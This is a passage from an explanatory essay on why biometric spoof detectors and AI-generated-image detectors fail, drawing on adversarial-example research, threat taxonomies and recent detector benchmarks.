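Some of the failures involve no learned classifier. Gelatine fingers probably succeeded because of the limits of fingerprint sensors. The finger-vein algorithm with a universal wolf followed a rule that engineers had written. In the Fideuram fraud, the cloned voice deceived a person.

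*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that inputs designed to deceive can also fool hand-written programs and human guards. The paper relates this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once someone makes it a target. In biometrics, for example, a fingerprint's ridge pattern is good evidence of identity until someone manufactures a copy.

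So the lessons apply more widely than the argument suggests, but machine learning is less to blame. Learning does add failures that nobody planned. For example, several detectors learned, roughly, to trust callers who pause before speaking, a rule no engineer would choose. Gilmer and colleagues warn that such failures may not show up in tests on data from the same source as the training data. They are not confined to deep networks either, since *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research, reports connections between attacks on deep networks and attacks on older learning algorithms.

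Thieves have good reason to fool a bank, but there is little evidence about real attackers. Most of the people who carried out the published attacks were researchers, hackers and journalists, some of whom broke into their own accounts, so these attacks are better evidence of what is possible than of what real attackers do.

Spam and malware provide more evidence of the second kind. Gilmer and colleagues describe spammers who misspelled words that filters associate with spam, or hid their text in images. They also say that companies often assume a determined attacker can beat their malware classifiers but still use them, for example to catch known malware used by unsophisticated criminals. A bank does something similar when it treats a voice match as weak evidence.

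The recurrence of failures across traits is harder to interpret. Suppose a failure had a 30% chance of arising in any one trait for reasons specific to that trait. It would then have a 0.3³, or about 3%, chance of arising independently in all three, so finding it in all three would be good evidence of a common cause.

Finding similar failures across biometric traits would not identify their cause. Researchers on different traits use similar neural networks, make many of their fakes in laboratories, and often test detectors on data from the same source as the training data. If these practices cause the failures, the failures will recur wherever researchers share the practices, and better data may fix them. Studying non-biometric classifiers can help show whether these practices are the cause.

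### Content and origin

Much research on robustness slightly alters a picture of a cat, for example, and tests whether a classifier still recognises the cat. People still can, so a different label is an error, and their success shows that a better classifier is possible. But whether a biometric sample is a spoof depends on where it came from, so a good enough copy may contain no evidence that a detector could use. Failures of that kind give no reason to expect a cat classifier to fail too.

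Comparators resemble image classifiers more closely. In *A Deep, Information-theoretic Framework for Robust Biometric Recognition*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe how an attacker could alter his own image until a comparator matches it to another user, with changes so slight that a person would still recognise him. The paper measures robustness as the smallest change that produces a match, averaged over pairs of people. Like the false acceptance rate, this average can hide the cases that are easiest to attack.

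### Attackers who need not be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit.

| Limit on the attacker's input | Example |
|---|---|
| It must look identical to a given input | They found no convincing real case |
| It must keep a given input's content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| It must not look suspicious | A banned visitor who walks past guards in disguise |
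| It must carry certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| None | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

Most papers on defences had concentrated on attacks like those in the top row, where the attacker can make only tiny changes to inputs he did not choose. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) still lists imperceptibility among the three main criteria for judging an attack, along with success rate and transfer to other models. But a thief alone with a stolen phone doesn't need his mask to look natural, and one talking to a bank employee only needs a plausible voice.

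Protection against small changes may be useless against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence at the time for a classifier of handwritten digits. It had withstood many attempts to fool the classifier by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only the background, by as much as they liked, and left the digits readable, the defence failed completely. Drawing random lines across a digit also worked, after a median of six tries. In Alavi's experiments with voices, training against worst-case noise similarly made a detector more vulnerable to filters on recordings from the internet.

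An even simpler attack is to submit ordinary inputs and hope for an error, as a zero-effort impostor does. A defence against elaborate attacks makes this simple attack more likely to succeed if it raises the ordinary error rate. In one comparison discussed by Gilmer and colleagues, a more robust image classifier was preferable to an unprotected one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A bank faces the same trade-off when deciding whether attacks are common enough to justify a spoof detector.

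Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his co-authors' argument that a classifier that errs on a larger share of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He thought that this share rarely matters, and that it matters more whether attackers can easily find errors, repeat them and use them against other models. The work on master voices supports his view. Random embeddings almost never match at a strict threshold, but the recordings that Marras and colleagues deliberately altered matched many people, though at a lenient threshold.

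### Options besides accepting the input

A bank that doubts a caller's identity can refuse her, ask her to try again or demand a key. Gilmer and colleagues recommend considering defences like these, which work outside the classifier, for other machine-learning systems too. For example, a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which would alert the owner to commands hidden in noise.

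Other systems have fewer ways to compensate for errors. A self-driving car can't use a second factor to authenticate a stop sign, although its designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since a vandal can knock one over. A website that checks an uploaded picture usually has no enrolled sample to compare it with, and the uploader may not know where the picture came from. If the detector is public, an attacker can also test as many pictures as they like on their own copy. An error rate that is tolerable in a bank can therefore be a serious problem for a website that relies on the detector alone.

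### Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images closely resemble spoof detectors because their labels also depend on origin. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, collected 126,600 images from 26 recent generators and matched them by topic with as many real ones. They tested 15 published detectors without retraining them and found accuracies from 39% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Three detectors labeled almost every image real, catching at most 0.2% of the fakes while classifying over 99% of the real images correctly. A different threshold would not have helped much, because the scores barely separated the two classes.

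Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images, including examples from all 26 generators, and tested them on the remaining images and on two other recent datasets. The table gives the accuracy of three existing detectors and of MAFDNet, which they designed.

| Detector | AIGI-26, as published | AIGI-26, retrained | DailyBench | Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
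| AIDE | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| MAFDNet | – | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

A fairly small number of examples greatly improved detection, so the original failures did not mean that the images lacked evidence. But much of the improvement disappeared on the other datasets. New generators can explain only part of this, because on DailyBench LTD still caught 94% of fakes but wrongly flagged 90% of real images. It had apparently learned what real images looked like in one collection, much as a voice detector can learn the recording conditions of one studio.

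The 15 published detectors may also have performed worse because Ding and colleagues re-encoded every image as a JPEG. This stopped detectors from using differences in file format as a shortcut, but the compression may have removed traces left by the image generators.

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, report much better transfer. Their detector, FOX, adapts a large model trained on unlabeled images. They tested it on 14 generators absent from its training data and measured the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real image. FOX averaged 97.4%, compared with 93.7% for the next best detector. On GPT-Image-2, one of the newest generators tested, FOX's AUC was 90.7%.

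This is strong evidence against the view that detectors always fail on new generators. It does not contradict the AIGI-26 results, since the detectors and images were mostly different and many of the 14 generators were several years old. The AUC is also calculated without setting a threshold, so it does not measure how many fakes a detector would miss in use.

The averages again obscure poor results on particular generators. B-Free, an existing detector, had a mean AUC of 93.3% without retraining. It was perfect on two older generators but scored only 66.8% on GPT-Image-1.5.

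Giakoumoglou and colleagues also compared ways of choosing among versions of a detector saved during training. Three versions each had an AUC of 99.9% on validation images from the training dataset, but their AUCs on images from five unfamiliar generators were 97.6%, 95.0% and 99.7%. The version that reached 99.7% was chosen by its performance on a separate collection of images. Alavi's small experiment with voice detectors also supported choosing a version this way.

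In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated scientific figures, a detector trained on figures from Google's Nano Banana was 97.6% accurate on that generator's figures but only 28.4% accurate on GPT's. Training on several generators raised the best average accuracy to 95.6%, but only for generators in the training data.

Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Detectors Fail* that more training images alone do not solve this. They search a generator's internal settings for images that the detector gets wrong, then train the detector on those. This improved detection of images from unfamiliar generators on several benchmarks. Resemble AI's search for weaknesses in its speech detector follows the same reasoning.

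None of these failures requires an attacker. Companies build image generators to please their customers, and a detector can still fail on the images. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares the problem to malware detection, where new families appear after a classifier is already in use. The original argument therefore needs correcting, because many failures on unfamiliar fakes come from a change in the data, which can happen to any classifier. An attacker makes the problem worse by looking for the most damaging change.

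### Where each lesson applies

The entries for systems outside biometrics rest mainly on image detectors, digit classifiers, spam filters and malware detectors.

| Lesson | Where researchers have found it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs says little about inputs an attacker chooses | All three traits, and outside biometrics |
| Detectors often miss fakes unlike those in their training data | All three traits, and outside biometrics |
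| A good average can hide a kind of fake that often succeeds | All three traits, and outside biometrics |
| An attacker's own body or speech can supply the signs of life | All three traits |
| One input can match many people | All three traits |
| Protection against one kind of change may not cover another | Voices, and outside biometrics |
| Adding or trimming silence can change the result | Voices only |
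| An ordinary telephone call carries no proof of which device captured the sample | Voices only |

Some gaps in the table may only reflect a lack of tests. Fingerprint detectors, for example, may also fail against changes that their training did not cover. Other gaps follow from the task. An image detector does not compare its input with an enrolled user, so it has no equivalent of a master fingerprint. Telephone calls lack a trusted sensor because of the telephone network itself, and better machine learning would not change that.
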